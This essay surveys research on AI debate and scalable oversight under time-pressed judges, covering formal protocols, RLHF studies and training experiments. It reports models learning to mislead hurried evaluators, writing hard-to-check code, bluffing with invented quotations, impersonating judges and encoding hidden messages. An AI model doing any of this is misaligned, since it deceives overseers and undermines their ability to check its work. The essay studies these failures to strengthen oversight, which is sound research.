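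An employer who rejects everyone is wrong only about deserving applicants. An employer who calls one boss at random never rejects a deserving applicant, but accepts each undeserving one up to half the time. If a third of applicants deserve the job, rejecting everyone is wrong a third of the time, and calling a random boss is wrong at most a third of the time. With any other share, at least one of these rules is wrong less often than that. The best rule for two jobs therefore never has an error rate above one-third.

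These models show that a listener who can make only one check must sometimes choose between accepting false claims and rejecting true ones. A debater who makes checks slower brings a judge with a fixed time budget closer to having only one check. The models do not show that speakers prefer slow arguments, because every check takes the same time and the speaker cannot make it longer.

### From proofs to trained debaters

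These results all describe what a debater could gain under given rules, and some depend on a rather naive judge. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the judge treats each fact as if nobody had picked it strategically. A person who knows that both sides are trying to win might recognise stalling, or might become so suspicious that they reject honest objections too.

The evidence for obfuscated arguments comes mainly from people who built them deliberately. Barnes said on AXRP that the team had written and looked over a number of them, but had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. Barnes thought that someone who knew mechanics might find some of the arguments fishy, but that a judge would have more trouble in an unfamiliar subject such as quantum physics. The examples show that people can write such arguments, but not how often another expert would fail to find the flaw.

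If slow arguments win slightly more often, training makes them more common, even if no debater plans to delay the judge. In the quitting model, an argument whose flaw takes ten minutes to find wins four times as often as one whose flaw takes two minutes, which would be a strong training signal. But trained models may not find such arguments, or may find easier ways to mislead the judge.

Training results so far are mixed. Guan and Hou (2026) found in *When Debate Fails* that small models did not learn the honest play that theory predicts, while *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reported more hopeful results.

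A more direct test would be to train two sets of debaters on the same questions, one with judges who can quit and the other with judges who must finish. At several points during training, new checkers with plenty of time would look for the flaws in the dishonest arguments. If debaters gain from delay when judges can quit, flaws should become harder to find mainly in that set. The checkers would also need to measure how long honest arguments take to verify, since honest and dishonest debaters might both be learning to write longer arguments.

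## What training on hurried human judgments produces

Nobody appears to have trained debaters both with judges who can quit and with judges who must finish. The closest evidence comes from experiments that trained a model to win approval, then gave people a few minutes each to judge its work. The best known, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025), reports that training made wrong answers more convincing without making answers more accurate. Critics later found serious faults in one of its two tasks.

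### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would teach a model to mislead people without being told to. The dishonest consultants in Michael and colleagues' study, by contrast, were required to by their role. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a QuALITY question and wrote an argument for it. An evaluator then had three minutes with the question, the argument and the story to decide which answer was right.

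The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. The problems have an average of 34 unit tests each, which run a program on a given input and check the output. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests. Evaluators had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs.

These time limits applied only to the evaluations. The rewards in training came from three other sources:

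- for reading, a reward model fitted to judgments that Khan and colleagues had collected without a time limit
- also for reading, a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers
- for programming, software that rewarded a program for passing the two easiest unit tests

The team chose the programming reward after a pilot in which evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward had a 0.59 correlation with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. Of the three sources, only the Chatbot Arena votes are likely to have been hurried. The experiment therefore mostly shows how models trained on imperfect rewards affect hurried people. It is weaker evidence of what happens when a model is trained on hurried judgments.

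Thirty-five freelancers evaluated the models' work on the reading task, and ten students evaluated it on the programming task. Each task had 250 questions. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but after training, people approved of the models' work more often and judged it less accurately.

| Reward in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
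| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, Khan and colleagues' judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance, even though they had the story in front of them. Some of these errors were abstentions, because an answer of "unsure" counted as rejecting the output. Approval in that row rose by only six points, although acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24 points. If about half of the answers were wrong, evaluators probably also accepted fewer of the right ones.

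Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after the model's training. On the programming task, their average time rose from 540 to 558 seconds, and they wrote slightly more tests. The team also dropped trainee programming evaluators whose answers looked as if ChatGPT had written them.

### Programs that were harder to check

Compared with the starting model's wrong programs, the trained model's had fewer helper functions (short named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated control flow, with nested loops and conditions. They contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They could also pass all of an evaluator's own three to five tests, whereas the starting model's typically failed the first one.

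In one case, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, while the trained model's program passed only 26.8%. The starting model's program was easier to reject because its fault was in a short, clearly separate function. The trained model's program had no such functions, so the evaluator relied on their own tests, and the program passed all of them.

The model probably learned to pass simple tests, and its code became harder to read as a side effect. Software ran two tests on each program and nobody read the code, so a clear program and a tangled one earned the same reward if both passed. Nothing in the reward encouraged the model to waste its checkers' time. Evaluators with ten minutes also rely on simple tests, so they missed the same bugs that the two tests missed.

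The study did not vary the time limit, so it cannot isolate the effect of time. The recorded times help little because evaluators used at least 90% of their allowance, so a program that needed 12 minutes of checking would have a similar recorded time to one that needed 40. Giving a random half of the evaluators an hour with the same outputs would have shown how many of the errors came from haste.

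One comparison suggests that the reward mattered and that the time limit alone did not make the wrong outputs so convincing. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge their outputs on 160 of the questions. Accuracy rose, and acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards.

### A reward model that could not see the story

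Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe their attempt to build on this work in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They reran the reading experiment from the original code and got the same pattern, with the reward rising while accuracy declined. They then noticed that the reward model was not given the story. It scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not be used to check whether the argument was right.

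The model in training could rarely determine the correct answer either, because the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether these openings contained enough information to determine the answer, and about 88% did not. GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when given the full story, so it probably understood them well enough to judge this. A model that cannot find the answer can still earn more reward by arguing better for a guess. In the reruns, the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

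The programming task had milder faults. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit could have pushed the model towards dense code, which would be another explanation for the tangled programs. The critics would still be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the training for the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

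They also tried shortening the stories again while keeping the newer model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore seems to explain why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the newer model or the prompts seem to explain why its accuracy didn't fall.

Chandna and colleagues conclude that reward hacking disappeared even with the shortened stories, because they define it as a rising reward with falling accuracy. But the original claim requires only that a model become more persuasive while its accuracy stays the same, and a model stuck near 50% accuracy could have done that. They did not rerun the human study, so nobody knows whether the model's wrong answers became more convincing. They repaired only one of the three settings, partly because each run occupied eight processors for about three days.

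They agree that training on human approval clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in products trained on their users' feedback. But they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers use paid annotators.

Wen and colleagues defended the flaws in the reward as part of the design, in a reply that the critics published with their findings. They said they had wanted to study a flawed supervisor, and had not prompted the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They pointed out that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They said they had hidden the story from the reward model to imitate people who cannot check a long article in a limited time.

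A reward model that never sees the story is an extreme version of a hurried judge, since even a person with three minutes can search the story for a quotation. Khan and colleagues' judges couldn't see the story either, but they had verified quotations and, in debates, an opponent who could answer false claims. The reply also doesn't justify shortening the story for the model in training, because an expert can still read the text when the judge is short of time.

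The critique gives no reason to doubt the human evaluators' verdicts. People who were able to check the arguments were still fooled by them, after training with a reward model that could not check them. One evaluator accepted an answer backed by invented figures because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". But the reading task is now only weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such arguments, since a developer who supplied the full text might well have got a more accurate model instead.

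The programming result is more convincing because its reward resembled how people checked programs. It is still weak evidence, since it comes from ten evaluators, with a *p*-value of 0.049.

### Debaters trained against a weaker judge

An opponent might keep a model from learning such tricks, since the opponent can expose an invented figure. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small model to debate copies of itself about QuALITY stories. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts from two earlier studies. It could not see the story, so the experiment limited the judge's information rather than its time.

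After training, the debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%, and judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training also made a consultant more persuasive, raising the rate at which the judge sided with it from 36% to 50%, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before training. The trained consultant quoted about 70% fewer, though that drop was barely statistically significant, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the consultant had learned habits that worked on one particular judge. A different model, GPT-4o, ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge had, but agreed with that judge much less about the consultants.

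Refutation seems to have added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time in debate and 75% when it read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Arnesen and colleagues do not rule out that stronger models will learn to confuse the judge and prolong debates.

More recent experiments use reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The judge sees the whole problem, but the solution is hard to check. In one 2026 experiment, a proposer solved competition problems, a critic attacked the solutions, and a much smaller model gave the verdict. A longer version added a reply from the proposer and a closing statement from the critic. In both versions, the proposer became more accurate than a model trained without a critic, but less accurate than one trained on the true answers. Each method had only one training run.

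However, the judge's verdicts got worse. In the longer version, their accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version, it first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the closing statement, when the proposer could no longer answer. The experimenters blame the rules, which rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected a solution and gave it the last word.

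A model can improve even as its judge gets worse because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose that 80% of solutions are right, and that the judge accepts only 20% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are then correct

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.35

or 35% of the time. But a right solution is still four times as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one, so training still favours right solutions. For a developer who wants only a better proposer, this may be good enough. It would be a disaster for one who relies on the verdicts themselves.

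*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a similar experiment at Google DeepMind in which the judge did better. The judge's verdicts steadily became less reliable when the proposer trained without a critic, but stayed about as reliable as before for much longer when it trained with one. The proposer's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% when it trained on the true answers.

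This success depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every case, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think that debaters will exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

In this study, the weaker judge that benefited from an added rebuttal was the same model with reasoning switched off and replies limited to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the question. This judge was the closest any of these experiments came to one with too little time to think.

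Two other ideas failed. Debates that could end in a draw did no better than training without a critic. The researchers also tried training without a critic but having the proposer write short numbered steps, so that the judge could check one step at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with ordinary solutions.

All the judges in these training experiments were language models. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but mostly did not help weaker models, so a person might recognize some of these bluffs. But a person might also give up on a long critique, whereas a model processes every word it receives.

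### How long the arguments took to check

None of these debate experiments measured how long an argument took to check. At most, they recorded the argument's length, which is a poor substitute because long arguments can be easy to follow and short ones can contain errors that are hard to spot.

In the Google DeepMind experiment, the judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial when the proposer trained without a critic. The judge never changed during training, so the solutions it was reading must have caused this. Almost a third of the way through training, about 90% of these solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic. This trick works by getting the judge to check less, whereas a dishonest debater in the quitting model gains by making the flaw take longer to find.

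Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) timed human checkers in an experiment without debate, reported in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem was correct, and measured the contractors' accuracy and how long they took to label a solution correctly.

When the team trained a model only to reach the right answer, the contractors became slower and less accurate at checking its solutions. The model began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not favor solutions that were hard to check. As with the tangled programs, the solutions became harder to check because the reward ignored clarity.

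Kirchner and colleagues then added a much smaller model, the verifier, to score the solutions. The larger model alternated between a helpful role, which rewarded correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky role, which rewarded wrong solutions that convinced it. After each round, the team trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest helpful and sneaky solutions. The method required problems with known answers, which developers often lack where oversight matters most.

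Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, until these were as easy to check as the starting model's. The helpful model was more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the one trained only on right answers. This is good evidence that the choice of reward can make a model's work slower or quicker to check.

The experiment provides less evidence about dishonest arguments. People became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions over the rounds, but this result comes from a pilot that the team describes as potentially flawed, and the main results include no checking times for these solutions. The 45-second limit also makes it impossible to tell how long the hardest solutions would have taken to check, and a time based only on correct labels leaves out every solution that fooled the checker.

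A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), leaves the original solver unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its solutions so that they are easier to check. This avoids the loss of accuracy, but the researchers assessed the improvement in clarity only qualitatively and left precise measurement with human participants for future work.

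## Debate rules that reduce what the judge must check

Rewriting a solution can make each part easier to check. Debate rules can also reduce how much the judge has to check by giving debaters more of the work. These rules range from simple limits on how much debaters can write to elaborate procedures that let a judge rule on an enormous argument after checking a small random sample of it.

### Length caps

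A length cap makes debaters choose and compress their best points, which the judge would otherwise have to do while reading. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words, which kept a whole debate to 600 words, or under two and a half minutes of reading. In the later OpenAI rules, Barnes and colleagues gave each debater only 250 characters per round, around 40 words, to state a claim and two to four supporting claims.

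Statements this short are often ambiguous, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose Alice argues for Y by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y, but words X so that it has two meanings. Under one meaning, X is true but does not imply Y, and under the other, X implies Y but is false. Whichever claim Bob attacks, Alice defends it using the meaning that makes that claim true.

This happened in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the displacement of the ice and air together does not change, so nothing spills. The debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when defending the increase, and the ice and air together when defending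 the spill.

Honest debaters also write vaguely when they have only 40 words, so judges can't simply rule against vague statements. A longer limit leaves room for definitions but gives the judge more to read. Barnes and colleagues saved some space by letting debaters number a phrase and refer back to it by number.

Caps also do nothing about claims that take ten words to state and an hour to verify.

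### Narrowing the debate to one disputed claim

Under the OpenAI rules, the debaters also have to find the point that decides the case:

1. Both debaters write their arguments at the same time.
2. Each raises objections to the other's argument.
3. Each concedes or contests the objections they receive.
4. The next round deals with a single contested objection.
5. When the debaters reach a maximum number of rounds or have nothing left to contest, the judge decides the final dispute. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

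In a small version of the debate about counting primes, the dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater says there are eight. They then disagree about whether there are five or four primes up to 10, and finally whether there are two or one from 6 to 10.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how this could work for a large change to a computer program. A reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value. The code's author traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system uses a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

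The judge's instructions also save work. The OpenAI team told judges to assume that exactly one debater was completely honest, so they could decide the case by catching a debater in one lie, without weighing two whole arguments against each other.

Narrowing the debate lets judges concentrate on the last round, but they may need to read the earlier ones to understand it. Each round can contain two arguments and two sets of objections, up to 1,000 characters in total, so five full rounds come to about 800 words.

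Ambiguity is still a problem, because a claim loses its context as the debate narrows. In the primes example, there are two primes "between 5 and 10" if the range includes 5, but the dishonest debater has then counted 5 twice. A dishonest debater may also try to move the debate to a dispute they can win. The OpenAI team had not settled who should choose which objection to pursue, so they let the dishonest debater choose, as a worst case. Under that rule, the honest debater could lose the whole debate because of one careless objection.

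In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask the two models to cooperate instead. The models start with different answers. In each turn, they identify the crux (the premise or step they disagree about), then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. If they agree, the judge only has to verify their shared answer. On three sets of expert-level questions, AI judges reached 62.1% accuracy with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. The method is meant for cases where one model starts with the right answer, so guessing between them would give about 50%.

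Jiang and colleagues' analysis shows why the judge matters less here. Suppose the models agree on the right answer in 55% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 25%, and still disagree in the remaining 20%. A judge who accepts every agreement and guesses in the other cases is right

0.55 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.65

or 65% of the time. A careful judge who gets 80% of the disagreements right reaches 71%. In an ordinary debate, where the models never agree, the same two judges would score 50% and 80%. Cooperation therefore makes the judge's haste less costly, but it also leaves even a careful judge with little chance of correcting the 25% of cases where the models agree on a wrong answer.

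Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They consider their method and debate similarly vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model. Their method could be more vulnerable, because once a dishonest model has persuaded the honest one, neither model will point out the error to the judge.

### Cross-examination outside the main transcript

In the proof that a judge needs to read only a few bits, "cross-examination" means naming a faulty step. Barnes and colleagues use the term for private questioning, which they introduced to deal with ambiguity. Bob can send a question of up to 200 characters to a copy of Alice from the moment she made a particular claim. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't tell which answer would help her later. Bob can ask about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

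In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask the copies whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If they usually say it means only the ice, the honest debater can point out that the total displacement need not have increased. If they usually include the air, the honest debater can point out that the air escapes rather than sinking. If the copies contradict one another, the judge can see that the dishonest debater has no fixed meaning in mind.

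The debaters do nearly all of this work. Ten questions and answers can total 4,000 characters, but an exchange that Bob shows the judge is at most 400 characters long, and it replaces an argument of up to 250. The judge spends no time on the questions Bob keeps to himself.

In theory, this kind of questioning extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed proofs a computer can check in exponential time. This assumes that each debater knows what the other knows, which is plausible for two copies of one AI model but not for two people.

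Nobody can copy a human debater, so the OpenAI team designed two substitutes. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return to the earlier round. The opponent then commits to an answer, and the debate restarts from there. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back. In the second, each debater has a partner who waits outside and later answers the same question without knowing how the debate has gone. The team had not tried the second version when they wrote about it.

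A dishonest debater can respond vaguely, for instance by saying that the question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues hoped the honest debater could show the judge this evasion, but they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still work. They also worried that questioning would create new ways to stall and force a draw. They report that questioning seemed promising in several practical examples but give no accuracy figures.

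Cross-examination doesn't help when neither debater knows where an argument's flaw is, as with obfuscated arguments. Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. The honest side was confident that they would squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But it could not find the mistake in the other side's argument.

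### Prover–estimator debate

Prover–estimator debate removes the need to find the flaw. Bob only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the steps:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
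4. They repeat the process with that subclaim.
5. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. Alice gains if Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.

In this version, the judge also checks in each round whether Bob's new estimates are consistent with his estimate for the larger claim. In the July 2026 version of the underlying paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues replace this check with a fixed calculation, so the judge gives only one verdict per debate. They also correct an error in their main theorem caused by their earlier definition of stability.

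An example shows why an obfuscated argument no longer pays. Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says the estimate is too low. If the judge now checks it, Alice gains 0.1 when it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gets

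0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

If Bob had to choose one subclaim to attack, as in ordinary debate, he would choose the wrong one nine times out of ten. Under these rules, he can admit without penalty that he doesn't know.

The rules also have to stop Bob from lying. Suppose he gives a true claim only a 10% chance. Alice splits the claim into strongly supported subclaims. If Bob rates these accurately, his estimates are inconsistent with the 10%, and Alice gains. If he also rates them too low, Alice keeps challenging his least accurate estimate until the judge exposes it. The stakes rise in each round, so her gain at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

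This defence works only if small errors about the subclaims can't produce a large error about the main claim. Suppose a theorem has a correct proof of 100 steps, and Bob says that exactly one step is wrong, with each step equally likely to be the wrong one. He is then giving the whole proof no chance of being correct, but each step a 99% chance, so Alice can catch him only in an error of one percentage point on any given step.

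Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. The number ρ measures how much errors can grow from one level of the argument to the next. It is 100 for the proof, but can be as low as 4 for a conclusion that would still hold without some of its evidence.

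In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes objected that this requirement excludes step-by-step proofs and any other argument in which every part must be true. The 2026 definition allows such arguments but makes them take more work, which is not much of an improvement. If each claim depends on two subclaims that must both be true, ρ is 2. Over ten levels, ρ must be raised to the tenth power, which gives 1,024. The argument also has 1,024 individual steps, so the judge might as well check them all.

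True claims that have only unstable arguments will therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish a true unstable argument from a false one. They suggest debaters could use computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and prover–estimator debate for the rest.

Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists whenever a claim has enough independent evidence. They leave open whether a human judge could tell that three pieces of evidence are independent. If the judge has to decide that too, the protocol saves the judge less work.

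Bob does most of the computation, and the upper bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims, this factor exceeds a billion. Bob must also know what Alice knows, and Irving acknowledged in the comments that the protocol could fail if Alice were a much stronger model. Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers Alice's average result over many questions, not every individual case.

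Guan and Hou trained small models to play the prover and the estimator, and used larger AI models in place of the human judge. In a sample debate after training, the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% and the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the theory. They blame a mismatch between the incentives it describes and what models learn from gradient-based training. They argue that small models alone don't explain the failure, though they list model size and shallow debates among the study's limitations.

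### Losing for an argument that is too fragile

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 makes stability a rule of the debate:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the result is above a limit agreed in advance, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation.
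4. They repeat the process with that subclaim. At the lowest level, the human judge decides a single claim, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

Bob doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers are false. He only has to understand how her argument fits together.

Take Li and colleagues' example of a claim that is true if most of the 99 papers in a field support it. If at most 49 do but Alice says that 66 do, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66. A random pick by Bob then finds a false one with a probability of at least

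17/66 ≈ 0.26

or slightly more than one in four. If she had said 50, a single false paper could decide the matter, and Bob might have to check all 50.

In this example, the sensitivity is the number of papers Alice relies on divided by the smallest number she could be wrong about if the claim is false. The sensitivity is 3.9 if she relies on 66 papers and 50 if she relies on 50 papers. The limit therefore determines how much support Alice needs.

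| Limit on sensitivity | Fewest papers Alice can rely on | Chance of catching a false claim in one run over three levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 66 | At least 1 in 64 |
| 10 | 55 | At least 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 | 50 | At least 1 in 125,000 |

A low limit reduces checking but rejects more true claims. If 60 papers support the claim, it is true, but with a limit of 4, Alice loses if she reports the number honestly. She may find a different argument. She could also exaggerate that 66 papers support it, which would pass the sensitivity test. Bob would have a one in 11 chance of picking one of the six papers she misreported.

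The savings grow with the number of levels. Suppose the verdict on each paper depends on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more. The full argument then has 99³ = 970,299 paths from top to bottom, and each run of the debate follows one of them. With a limit of 4, a run has at least a 1 in 4³ = 64 chance of catching a false claim, so 191 runs give at least a 95% chance of catching it.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the verifier in formal debate protocols is an algorithm that uses only a few human judgments. In this protocol, the human judge gives one verdict at the end of each run. The debaters do the rest of the work, and how much they do relative to the judge can vary a great deal.

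| Method | Human verdicts | Work for the debaters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check the full argument | 970,299 | Alice writes out every path |
| Cross-examine the full argument | 1 | Alice writes out every path and Bob looks for the flaw |
| Sensitivity limit of 4 | 191 for a 95% chance of catching a false claim | Alice gives 297 answers per run, or up to 56,727 in total, and Bob does three calculations per run |

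At ten minutes per verdict, 191 verdicts would take about 32 hours, compared with more than 160,000 hours for the full argument. A single verdict would take far less of the judge's time, but the debaters might be unable to write out and search an argument of that size.

The new protocol also has a stronger guarantee than prover–estimator debate. The guarantee applies to each question separately, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

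Li and colleagues' lower bound shows how little room there is for improvement. With *d* levels that each have a sensitivity of at least ρ, a method that is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρ^*d*

judgments. For 95% accuracy in the example with 64, that is 58 judgments, so a better protocol might need a third of the 191 but could not manage with ten. The total includes any human judgments that Bob consults himself, so giving him some of the judge's checks does not get around the limit.

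This limit applies only while human judgment remains a black box. Some classical proof systems are more efficient because they use the structure of a computation. To use the same methods here, researchers would have to read human judgment like a computer program, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They leave open whether weaker access would be enough.

### Honest arguments with a hidden aim

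A debater can influence what a judge believes about other questions even when the judge reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could prove that it is with true evidence chosen to also suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge was never asked about the cause, and the opponent may have no false statement to challenge.

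The September 2026 paper analyses a debate in which Alice reports a probability at each step of a computation. She shifts each report slightly up or down to encode a hidden message. If the shifts are small enough, her chance of winning hardly changes, because an honest opponent can't tell them from ordinary estimation errors. But the shifts add up over the rounds, so a long enough transcript can reveal much of the message.

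Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge Alice's average error over many rounds as well as her error in a single round. This makes persistent shifts easier to detect, but the verifier has to examine 100 rounds instead of one to detect a shift one-tenth as large. That adds back some of the work that the other rules remove. Shorter debates might also help by leaving less room for a hidden message, though the researchers say this would need its own analysis.

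These results measure how much information a transcript contains, but do not show that a person would notice the hidden message or believe it. A hurried judge might miss a faint pattern spread over hundreds of rounds, but might also accept the story about neglected maintenance without wondering why the debater chose that evidence.

### Tired and impatient judges

No published experiment appears to have tested any of these rules with people known to be tired or impatient. Carro and colleagues chose their word limit to hold people's attention, but they gave everyone the same limit, so their results don't show whether it worked. Barnes and colleagues developed narrowing and cross-examination mostly in a small internal group. Their target of ten minutes per judge addresses time pressure, but they report no comparison between rested and tired judges. The experiments on disagreement resolution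 and prover–estimator debate used AI models as judges, and the work on sensitivity limits and hidden messages is purely mathematical.

Even rare lapses could be costly under the October 2026 protocol. Suppose Alice is honest, the judge gives 191 verdicts, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that all of them are right is

0.99¹⁹¹ ≈ 0.15

or 15%. If a single loss is enough to reject Alice's claim, this judge will reject 85% of true claims.

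The rules could allow Alice a few losses. But she would lose about 1% of runs when her claim is true and might lose only 2.5% when it is false. To tell these rates apart with at most about a 5% risk of error either way, developers would need around 800 verdicts, four times as many as with a perfect judge. Asking one person to give all of them would make lapses more likely.

Each run ends with a separate question, so developers could have hundreds of different people judge them. Unlike a compulsory extra round, this would not require anyone to read for longer. It would reduce fatigue but not the mistakes that most people share, so a dishonest debater could still steer the debate towards claims that people consistently misjudge. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's protocol, Irving called systematic human bias "a big issue" that needed more work.
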